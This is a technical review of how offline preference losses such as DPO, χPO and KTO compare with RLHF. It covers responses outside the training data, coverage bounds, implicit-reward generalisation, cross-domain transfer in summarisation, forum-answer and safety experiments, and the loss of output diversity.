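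## What an offline loss leaves open for responses outside its data

Sampling from the model during training adds its current responses to the data. Without these samples, a model can fit every preference pair and still put most of its probability on responses outside the data.

### Three responses and one pair

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible responses in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* The reference model writes the chosen and rejected responses half the time each and never writes the third. The DPO loss for the pair reaches its minimum whenever the rejected response has probability zero, so a policy that writes the chosen response 10% of the time and the third response 90% of the time minimises the loss. RLHF can't produce that policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor and the third response's probability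 therefore stays at zero. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that does so.

The theorem assumes exact minimisers and a policy that can take any form. A reference probability of exactly zero is also an idealisation, because a softmax gives every response some probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define DPO to exclude policies that give any probability to a response with zero probability under the reference model.

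The same freedom exists without the zero, however. Suppose that the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses 40% each and the third 20%. With $\beta=1$, which makes the differences easier to see, the losses are:

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Third | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Third response unchanged | 75% | 5% | 20% | 0.065 | −0.54 | −0.29 |
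| Third response gains | 15% | 1% | 84% | 0.065 | −0.25 | −0.66 |

Both trained policies make the chosen response 15 times as likely as the rejected one, so their DPO losses are equal. APO-zero has a clearly lower loss when the third response stays at 20%, and its loss is lowest when the policy always writes the chosen response. APO-down has a lower loss when probability moves to the third response. Moving probability there is right if the third response is better than the chosen one and wrong if it is nonsense, but the pair contains no information about which. The KL penalty in RLHF does cover the third response, and the KL divergence is 0.37 for the policy that leaves that response unchanged and 1.02 for the other.

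An anchor on the chosen response therefore limits how much probability can leave the pair, but the limit is weak in practice. With $\beta=0.1$, APO-zero's losses for the two trained policies are nearly equal, at −0.068 and −0.067. Real responses are also so unlikely that even after the chosen one becomes much more likely, the model almost always writes something else. The anchor also doesn't affect how probability is distributed among the uncovered responses. If the third response in the table were two responses, one good and one harmful, APO-zero's loss would be the same however the 20% was split between them.

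### Which policy training finds

The table shows which policies fit the pair, but not which of them training would reach. Suppose first that the model stores a separate logit for each response. A DPO step then raises the chosen response's logit by some amount $s$, lowers the rejected one's by $s$ and leaves the third one's alone. The third response's probability still changes, because the three must sum to one:

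$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_3)\approx s\,\big[\pi_\theta(y_l)-\pi_\theta(y_w)\big]$$

The third response's probability rises only while the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one. From the starting point in the table, it falls from 20% to 11% by the time the chosen response is 15 times as likely as the rejected one. If the chosen response instead starts at 10% and the rejected one at 70%, the same change in their log-ratios raises the third from 20% to 26%. This second case resembles datasets in which the model being trained wrote the rejected responses and a stronger model wrote the chosen ones. APO-zero's first step has the same direction as DPO's, so it initially moves the third response the same way.

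A real model shares its parameters between responses, and Xu and colleagues tested this case with small neural networks, eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model trained on the same pairs also scored some responses outside the data too high, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

Sharing parameters can also help. In a simplified version of an example from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), one parameter $t$ sets the logits of three responses to $-t$, 0 and $t$, and each response starts with probability one third. The preference pairs favour the response with logit 0 over the one with logit $-t$. Raising $t$ fits these pairs, but it also makes the third response, which appears in no pair, more likely and the chosen response less likely. The chosen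 response can never be more likely than it was at the start.

If quality increases in the same direction as the logits, the third response is the best one and DPO has found it without any comparison involving it. The fall in the chosen response's probability is then a sign of success. But DPO makes the same updates if the third response is bad, and when all the labels agree, it keeps raising $t$ without limit. The anchor in APO-zero limits the extrapolation, whether it is right or wrong. With $\beta=1$, APO-zero's loss is lowest when the third response has 78% of the probability and the chosen one 18%.

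Song and colleagues simulated both possibilities. With 100 responses described by 16 features, and 10,000 pairs drawn from half of the responses, DPO and online training both made the preferred responses less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. With 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the half outside the data, regardless of quality. If all the responses started out equally likely, the loss alone can't explain that rise, because each plain gradient step adds as much to the logit of one response in the data as it takes from another. This can't push the total probability of the responses in the data below its starting value. The optimiser or an uneven starting policy may have contributed.

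### Coverage

Coverage measures how well the responses in a dataset represent what a policy might write. Song and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs. It covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if, for every prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

With $C=10$, the policy is at most ten times as likely as the reference model to generate any given response. Global coverage requires this bound to hold with the same $C$ for every policy training could produce. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

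According to Song and colleagues, DPO and IPO need global coverage, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF. Let $J$ be the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference model. The shortfalls from the best policy $\pi^*$ are then at most of the order

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\lesssim C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\lesssim C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

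The local constant is never larger than the global one. RLHF can rely on the local constant because developers normally clip or rescale the reward model's scores. If the scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the best policy for that reward model has a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most $2R'/\beta$, or 20 for $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio, and the loss does not bound it for responses the data doesn't cover.

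To show that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues again use a reference model that gives a third response zero probability. Suppose the implicit rewards of the two covered responses are each only 0.01 too low. With $\beta=0.1$, their probabilities then add up to $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, and the third response gets the remaining 10%. If the error were 0.1, the third response would get 63%. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases, so $J$ is minus infinity. This example improves on the one from Xu and colleagues, which needs labels that always agree and therefore an unbounded true reward.

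Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that DPO might never return such a policy. The objection is fair, because the proof shows that an accurate implicit reward on covered responses is compatible with failure, but not that training leads there. The proof also relies on an idealised reference probability of zero. For a real language model, the global constant is finite but enormous. If a policy could learn to always write one response with a reference log-probability of −50, the constant would be at least $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. DPO's bound would still hold, but it would guarantee nothing useful. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be exponentially large too, so the theory shows which method has the better guarantee, but not how much better it performs.

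Their experiments with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) test this explanation more directly. HyPO keeps the DPO loss on offline pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples. These samples need no labels or reward model, so any improvement comes from constraining the policy's outputs, not from new preference judgements. Replacing DPO with HyPO raised the win rate of Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It also raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.4% to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still scored below published PPO results on the summaries, so the missing KL term does not explain the whole gap between offline and online training.

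### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Huang and colleagues try to reduce the need for coverage without any new samples. They think that the KL penalty is too weak. It grows with the logarithm of $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so a moderate overestimate of a response's reward can outweigh the penalty for making that response thousands of times as likely. They add the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of the ratio:

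$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(z-1)^2\right]$$

The KL penalty stays in the objective because it keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires. Repeating DPO's derivation with both penalties replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$. The loss of chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\phi(z_w)-\phi(z_l)]\big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

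where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses. The method also clips the expression inside $\sigma$ to a fixed range.

If $\beta=0.1$ and the normalising term stays the same, one extra unit of reward makes a response that starts at a ratio of 1 only 8.8 times as likely, compared with about 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone. In general, the largest ratio in the optimal policy grows in proportion to the reward divided by $\beta$ rather than exponentially.

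The change does not anchor the chosen response. In the first DPO example, the margin was always 1.5. With χPO, the margin before clipping is 16.3 when the chosen log-probability rises by 5 and the rejected one falls by 10, but it is still 1.5 when the chosen one falls by 5 and the rejected one by 20. χPO therefore increases the margin much more than DPO does when the chosen response becomes more likely, but gives almost the same loss as DPO when both responses become less likely.

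A four-response example from Huang and colleagues shows the intended benefit. One safe response has a reference probability of 50% and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have 5% each, and one of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0. A common response with a reward of 0 takes the remaining 40%. A dataset of ten pairs has about a 12% chance of containing neither rare response. The data then can't show which of them is good, and the fitted reward may have them the wrong way round. In that case, with $\beta=0.1$, the policies would be:

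| Policy | Safe response | Bad rare response | The other two | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | Under 0.1% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |

DPO lowers the probability of both responses that the data can contain. This is the displacement described earlier, caused here by a wrong guess about a response nobody compared. χPO also raises the bad response's probability, but it keeps most of the probability on the safe response. A higher $\beta$ would make DPO more cautious, but DPO would then learn less from correct labels. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate version of the example, no value of $\beta$ lets DPO balance these two effects as well as χPO does. Adding a likelihood term to DPO, averaged over the reference model's responses, fails on the same kind of problem.

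Their main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. With $n$ pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in average reward is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of the order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi^*}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ limits the range of the implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. The bound depends on how well the data cover $\pi^*$, but no longer on how well they cover other policies.

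This guarantee also needs an idealised policy class. The reference model must have written both responses in every pair, the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the model must be able to represent the best policy exactly, and training must find the best fit to the data. The implicit rewards of any two responses must also differ by at most $V$, even if neither is in the data. The loss can't enforce this last condition, because it clips differences only within the training pairs. Huang and colleagues argue that the condition isn't restrictive in theory, since the best policy meets it and one could discard every policy that doesn't, but they concede that discarding them may be difficult in practice. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 for $R=1$ and 22,000 for $R=5$. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

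### When the model can't represent the right reward

DPO's derivation also requires a model that can represent the optimal policy for the true reward. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so it may have no parameter setting whose implicit reward matches the true one, in which case the model is misspecified. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then finds the closest available match to the true preference probabilities, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data.

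They give an example with responses A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. A single parameter $\theta$ makes their probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta=0$ all three are equally likely, so coverage is as good as it can be. Suppose that the dataset is unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and $\beta=1$. The result still depends on which responses the pairs compare:

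| Comparisons in the data | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Equal numbers of each kind | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Almost all between A and C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |

In the last row, DPO correctly learns that A is better than C, but it can express this only by raising $\theta$, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. An anchor wouldn't help, because A has already risen and C has fallen, as APO-zero's two terms favour. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not finish below the starting average reward, even with the same single parameter, because staying at $\theta=0$ incurs no KL penalty.

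This is consistent with the theorem that global coverage is sufficient for DPO. The theorem assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, and here no value of $\theta$ makes it accurate.

Gopalan and colleagues derive their general results for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model and its implicit reward is almost linear in the parameters. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fitted reward can take values the model can't represent. They report that language models trained with AuxDPO match held-out human preferences better than those trained with DPO. This result fits their explanation, but a one-parameter example can't show how badly misspecified a model with billions of parameters is. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) concerns an implicit assumption behind the claim that the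 two methods are equivalent.

### The implicit reward as a judge

A model trained with DPO can also rank responses that other models wrote, by comparing the implicit rewards it assigns them. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, left open how well it would generalise out of distribution compared with an explicit reward function.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model from the same three language models. The training pairs came from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dialogues or UltraFeedback. They then measured how often each reward model scored the preferred response higher (50% by chance), both on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

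| Model | Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
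| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On average, the implicit reward and the explicit reward model are equally accurate on the dataset they learned from, but the explicit model is 2.8 points more accurate on other datasets. Changing the dataset lowers the accuracy of both by much more than this difference. The implicit reward was also less accurate when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts or only the models that wrote the responses. But after training on Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset.

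The difference matters when a developer uses the reward to label new pairs. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B with new prompts and responses. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10.1% after the initial DPO to 13.9% when the explicit reward model was used to label the pairs, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used.

A model's implicit reward can recognise correct responses that the model cannot write. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit one on 98.0%, yet the model could not write a single correct cycle.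 This is evidence against blaming the implicit reward's failures on the same model having to write good responses as well as recognise them. It also shows that high accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to what the model will produce.

Razin and colleagues instead trace the problem to the wording of the responses. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden representation of the whole response. If only the layer that computes the score learns, a training step on one pair changes the score of an unseen response in proportion to

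$$h\cdot(h_w-h_l)$$

where $h$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the unseen, chosen and rejected responses. Similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains too. The implicit reward depends in addition on whether the tokens match. If a paraphrase uses a different word where the chosen response's word would also fit, the two words compete for the same probability, and raising one can lower the other.

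They prove an extreme version of this for the case where training responses are one token long and hidden representations are fixed. The implicit reward then ranks unseen tokens with exactly 50% accuracy, however good the representations are. As with the third response with its own logit, training never changes the scores of unseen tokens, so their implicit rewards stay tied. Real training also changes the representations, which breaks the tie but doesn't guarantee the right order.

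In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to favour four handwritten statements of agreement over four of disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models were both perfectly accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward models had learned to rank the paraphrases in the wrong order. Repeating so few responses across all the prompts probably made the models more likely to learn the exact words.

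The pattern was less extreme with ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. The explicit reward models were more accurate than the implicit rewards on both the original test set and these altered versions, but the implicit rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code.

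Most of the datasets in the table contain chat or summaries, so a new dataset often means familiar kinds of answer in different words, which is where the implicit reward should do worst. This may explain why the table shows a consistent deficit despite that last result. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, Lin and colleagues found that neither the implicit reward nor the explicit reward model was consistently more accurate for Gemma-2B. The implicit reward scored 73.6% against the explicit model's 62.0% after training on Arena, but 65.0% against 70.3% after HH and 71.7% against 83.0% after UltraFeedback.

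## Transfer from one domain to another

Developers often have preference pairs for one kind of text but need a model that writes another kind well. Lin and colleagues found that the reward implied by DPO ranks responses less accurately on unfamiliar datasets, but ranking accuracy does not measure how well the trained model writes in a new domain. The model's writing there depends on how much of the improvement from training carries over, and perhaps on the loss.

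### Fine-tuning and RLHF on news articles

The standard experiment predates most of the offline losses. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, which takes 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person, and each method's score was the share of comparisons its summaries won.

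RLHF produced better summaries than SFT in both domains, and best-of-16 did better than RLHF. All three scored lower on news by similar amounts, so RLHF's generalisation gap was no smaller than SFT's.

Kirk and colleagues also conclude that best-of-16's drop came from the summaries the SFT model generated, not from how the reward model selected among them. The reward model matched human preferences on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs, a small decline considering that people agree with each other less about the news summaries. Best-of-16 also had the same gap as SFT, and it should have lost more if the reward model had become much worse on news.

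RLHF had a clearer advantage over SFT when the shift was harder. On instructions with several steps that built on each other, its performance dropped much less than SFT's. On AlpacaEval, an easier shift, the two dropped by about the same amount. Yet RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the source instructions, so comparing the drops can miss a difference that a direct comparison of the models detects.

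### Five preference methods and three shifts

Karouzos and colleagues extended this comparison to offline losses. They started from two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and trained each with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO, as well as with SFT alone. They used three pairs of domains:

| Task | Source domain | Target domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts | News articles | Win rate against the reference summary |
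| Helpful answers | Questions from an engineering forum | Questions from a cooking forum | Win rate against the preferred forum answer |
| Safety | Prompts about cybercrime | Prompts about violence and physical harm | Share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool does not flag |

In most runs, the preference pairs came only from the source domain. The researchers varied the SFT stage before preference training, using responses from the source domain, the target domain or both, and skipped it in some runs with the offline losses. The win rates are based on GPT-5-nano's judgments.

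### Why the gap is a poor ranking

The table gives summarisation win rates for Llama, in per cent. Training for every model below the first row began with SFT on Reddit summaries, and all the preference data also came from Reddit.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 |
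| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

DPO has a larger gap than SFT or GRPO, but on news it scores 22 points higher than SFT and within a point of GRPO. SFT's smaller gap is therefore no reason to choose it for news summaries, and these scores give little reason to choose between DPO and GRPO.

The change in the gap between source and target performance equals the gain on the source domain minus the gain on the target domain. Compared with SFT, DPO gained 30.3 points on Reddit (the source) and 22.0 on news (the target), so the gap grew by 8.3 points even though nearly three quarters of the gain transferred. GRPO gained only 3.0 points on Reddit but 22.7 on news, so the gap shrank by 19.7 points.

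Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO overfits to cues specific to the source domain. This may explain why its score rose more on Reddit than on news, but a model that had learned only Reddit-specific cues would not have improved so much on news. The researchers evaluated only the final version of each model, so an earlier version of the DPO model could have scored higher on news.

Ranking the methods by gap would be misleading. For example, PPO has by far the lowest gap, partly because it scored 15 points below SFT on Reddit. Its news score is the highest in the table, but less than 2 points above DPO's.

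### No gap and no improvement

A gap near zero can also mean that training had no effect. After SFT and DPO on Reddit data, OLMo won 40.74% of comparisons on Reddit and 41.70% on news. Before this training, it had won 41.78% and 39.14%. The gap of −0.96 points is therefore not evidence of good generalisation, because training had produced almost no improvement.

When the SFT stage instead used summaries from both domains, DPO on the same Reddit pairs raised OLMo to 87.78% on Reddit and 66.90% on news. The news score rose by 25 points, and the gap between the two domains grew to 20.88 points.

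It is unclear why including news summaries in the SFT stage would double the score on Reddit. Mixed SFT alone did not have this effect, since OLMo scored only 41.50% on Reddit and 40.40% on news before DPO. KTO followed the same pattern as DPO, so one failed run can't explain the difference, although a fault shared by the Reddit-only runs could. OLMo's results therefore support the claim that the gap can be misleading more strongly than the claim that mixed SFT is essential.

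Karouzos and colleagues' Llama results on forum questions don't show that anything DPO taught carried over from engineering, the source domain, to cooking, though they describe helpfulness as largely unaffected by the move. The untrained model scored 54.59% on engineering and 61.37% on cooking. SFT alone raised the engineering score to 60.74%, and adding DPO left it almost unchanged at 60.73%. After both stages, the cooking score was 61.45%, barely above the untrained model's.

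### Engineering answers to cooking questions

The judge may also have missed a change in the cooking answers. One user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour the meat. The model trained on engineering answers wrote mostly about smoke, flare-ups and keeping the pan from burning, while a version whose SFT stage included cooking answers wrote about stock and gravy. The ordinary judge often rated the two styles as similarly helpful.

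Karouzos and colleagues suspect that win rates give too much weight to structure and confidence and too little to whether an answer suits its domain. They also wrote a second prompt asking the judge to assess accuracy, usefulness, and whether the response sounded like a professional cook and avoided engineering jargon. A near-zero gap under the ordinary prompt doesn't show how well a model would meet the second prompt's criteria.

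The better prompt depends on whether the developer wants the model simply to answer cooking questions or to answer them as a cook would. Someone who wants to know why the pan smokes may be better served by the engineer's answer, while a cooking website may want its usual style.

A check against human judgements doesn't resolve this. Three volunteers per domain compared 60 pairs of answers, and the judge agreed with individual volunteers on 62% to 80% of the pairs that were not ties. The volunteers agreed with each other 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. The judge therefore agreed with volunteers about as often as they agreed with each other, but the volunteers judged only which response was more helpful and did not need any expertise in the subject.

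### From cybercrime to violence

On the safety task, where all the preference pairs concerned cybercrime, the results depended heavily on the steps before preference training. The table gives KTO's safety scores in per cent.

| SFT before KTO | Llama: violence | OLMo: cybercrime | OLMo: violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before any training | 32.9 | 35.9 | 48.2 |
| None | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| Cybercrime responses | 35.5 | 65.7 | 61.6 |
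| Responses from both domains | 64.1 | 70.9 | 65.0 |
| Violence responses | 60.9 | 71.5 | 59.3 |

KTO applied directly to the pretrained model gave the best violence scores for both Llama and OLMo. It more than doubled Llama's score, although its training data included no prompts from the violence category. SFT on cybercrime responses removed nearly all of KTO's gain for Llama and about half for OLMo. One possible reason is that the safer of two responses may still contain harmful advice, which SFT teaches the model to imitate.

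DPO was weaker than KTO without an SFT stage. OLMo scored 55.2% on cybercrime and 58.1% on violence with DPO, and Llama reached only about 43% on violence in two of the settings that used cybercrime preferences. But after mixed SFT, OLMo scored 65.7% on violence with DPO and 65.0% with KTO. DPO again had the larger gap between cybercrime and violence, 17 points against 6 for KTO, because it had done much better on cybercrime.

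The safety score measures only whether the moderation tool flagged a response, so an irrelevant or incoherent answer can get a perfect score. This is a particular concern for a pretrained model that has had no SFT. Without a measure of usefulness, KTO's high scores don't show that the model learned to handle dangerous requests well.

### DPO did better in another safety test

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) found a different order in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They first trained LLaMA-7B with SFT on ordinary instructions, then applied each method to a mixture of instruction pairs and safety pairs. Each safety pair contained one safe and one unsafe response from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of responses with human safety labels. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered instead of refusing. The BeaverTails and DataAdvisor prompts came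 from outside the training dataset.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |

DPO and KTO were less than 3 points apart on the source prompts but almost 35 points apart on DataAdvisor. PPO was worse than KTO on the source prompts but far better on both of the other datasets, so testing only on the source domain would not have revealed the most important differences.

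Janiak and colleagues attribute ORPO's weak transfer to the supervised term in its loss. KTO has no such term, so its weak transfer needs another explanation. The researchers trained KTO with $\beta=0.5$ and DPO with $\beta=0.1$, using the same learning rate. KTO's updates therefore shrank after a much smaller change in log-probability, which may explain part of its weak transfer.

The two studies conflict less than their rankings suggest. KTO did best for Karouzos and colleagues without an SFT stage, whereas every preference method in the table above was applied after SFT. When KTO followed SFT on cybercrime responses, Llama gained less than 3 points on violence. The training pairs also differed, as Janiak and colleagues used only safety comparisons between a safe and an unsafe response.

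Both experiments are limited in how they define a new domain. Janiak and colleagues point out that safety datasets cover many kinds of harm, which makes it hard to tell which prompts resemble the training data. Karouzos and colleagues separated the categories explicitly, but tested only one pair.

The losses differed much less in factual accuracy on harmless instructions. Janiak and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether each response was at least as accurate and complete as a reference. From the source instructions to AlpacaEval, the share that passed fell by 12.5 points for KTO, 14.6 for DPO, 16.0 for ORPO and 17.3 for PPO. It fell by 14.1 points for SFT, so preference training had no consistent effect on the size of the drop.

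### Adding data from the target domain

News summaries in the SFT stage helped Llama even without any preference labels for news. The table gives its win rates on news articles:

| Training data | SFT only | DPO | KTO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit SFT, Reddit preferences | 36.1 | 58.1 | 51.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed SFT, Reddit preferences | 57.3 | 68.5 | 55.4 | 60.7 |
| News SFT, Reddit preferences | 54.9 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 63.1 |
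| News data from a teacher model | 83.4 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 80.2 |

Mixed SFT followed by DPO gave the best result without the teacher. After SFT on news alone, DPO raised the news score by only 1.9 points and the Reddit score by 1.6, whereas after Reddit SFT it raised the Reddit score by 30 points.

The order of the stages also mattered. When Karouzos and colleagues used news SFT, then Reddit SFT, then DPO on Reddit pairs, the win rate rose to 91.88% on Reddit and 65.56% on news. Compared with going straight from news SFT to DPO, adding the Reddit SFT step more than doubled the gap between the two domains, but it also raised the news win rate by almost 9 points. They think this step reacquaints the model with the task before preference training. With SFT alone, the win rate on news was 56.40% when training went from news to Reddit and 35.22% in the reverse order.

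The last row of the table uses pseudo-labelling, which needs no human preference labels in the target domain. A teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three summaries of each news article. Each summary became the chosen response in a pair, with the existing reference summary as the rejected one. SFT used only the teacher's summaries, the offline losses used the pairs, and the online methods used a reward model trained on those pairs.

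Pseudo-labelling helped more than any choice of loss in the other rows. SFT did at least as well as every preference method, so Llama could get the full benefit by imitating the teacher. SFT also performed best on D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' Stronger Preferred dataset, although contrasting chosen and rejected responses did much less harm in the news experiment than it did there.

The large gain on news depends on how it was measured. GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's response to the reference in 96.5% of 200 news pairs, and it also judged the trained models' summaries against references of the same kind. Training therefore taught the models to write in a way that this judge was already known to prefer. The summaries may well be better, but establishing by how much would require an independent human evaluation.

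A tenth of the teacher data was enough for SFT to score 83.7% on news, KTO 84.4% and DPO 77.1%. This suggests that the models mainly learned a general way of writing summaries, which doesn't require hundreds of thousands of examples.

Teacher data also had a large effect on safety. KTO scored 95.5% on violence with Llama and 95.8% with OLMo. For this task, the teacher was told to decline harmful requests and offer safe alternatives, so its responses demonstrated the desired behaviour. These runs measure how well the student learns from examples in the target domain, whereas the cybercrime-only runs measure transfer.

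### The loss of diversity

A model's outputs can win more comparisons and still become less varied. Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries of each post and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. The summaries were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a tendency to write in one style whatever the input.

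When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, both performance and diversity fell, even though a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the SFT model and might be expected to preserve diversity. Adjusting the penalty therefore offered no way to trade some performance for more diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues used the same kind of test on Llama's news summaries. The table gives their measure of variety in meaning, which is one minus the average similarity between 16 summaries of the same article.

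| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Mixed SFT, Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| News data from the teacher | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With Reddit data alone, DPO roughly halved diversity relative to SFT, while KTO reduced it only slightly. DPO's result fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that DPO updates concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. In the first row, PPO has the lowest value and GRPO's is below KTO's, which fits poorly with Karouzos and colleagues' claim that online training preserves diversity. The claim fits the teacher data much better, where both online methods stayed well above the rest.

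The preference losses can't be the main cause of the collapse with teacher data, because SFT collapsed just as far. The teacher's summaries were uniform, and the models learned to write the same way. Their summaries of articles about food trends, Greek islands and the rules of football all began "The article discusses" and continued with what the author argued or advised.

The preference pairs may have reinforced this, because the teacher wrote every chosen response and none of the rejected ones, much as in the fixed-pair datasets that Curci and colleagues criticised.

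Less variety can suit summarisation, because summaries of one article should agree on its facts. Summaries from the models trained on teacher data contradicted each other less. The same uniformity would be a serious drawback in fiction or brainstorming. It would also hinder further rounds of preference training, which need responses that differ enough to compare.

### How far the experiments isolate the loss

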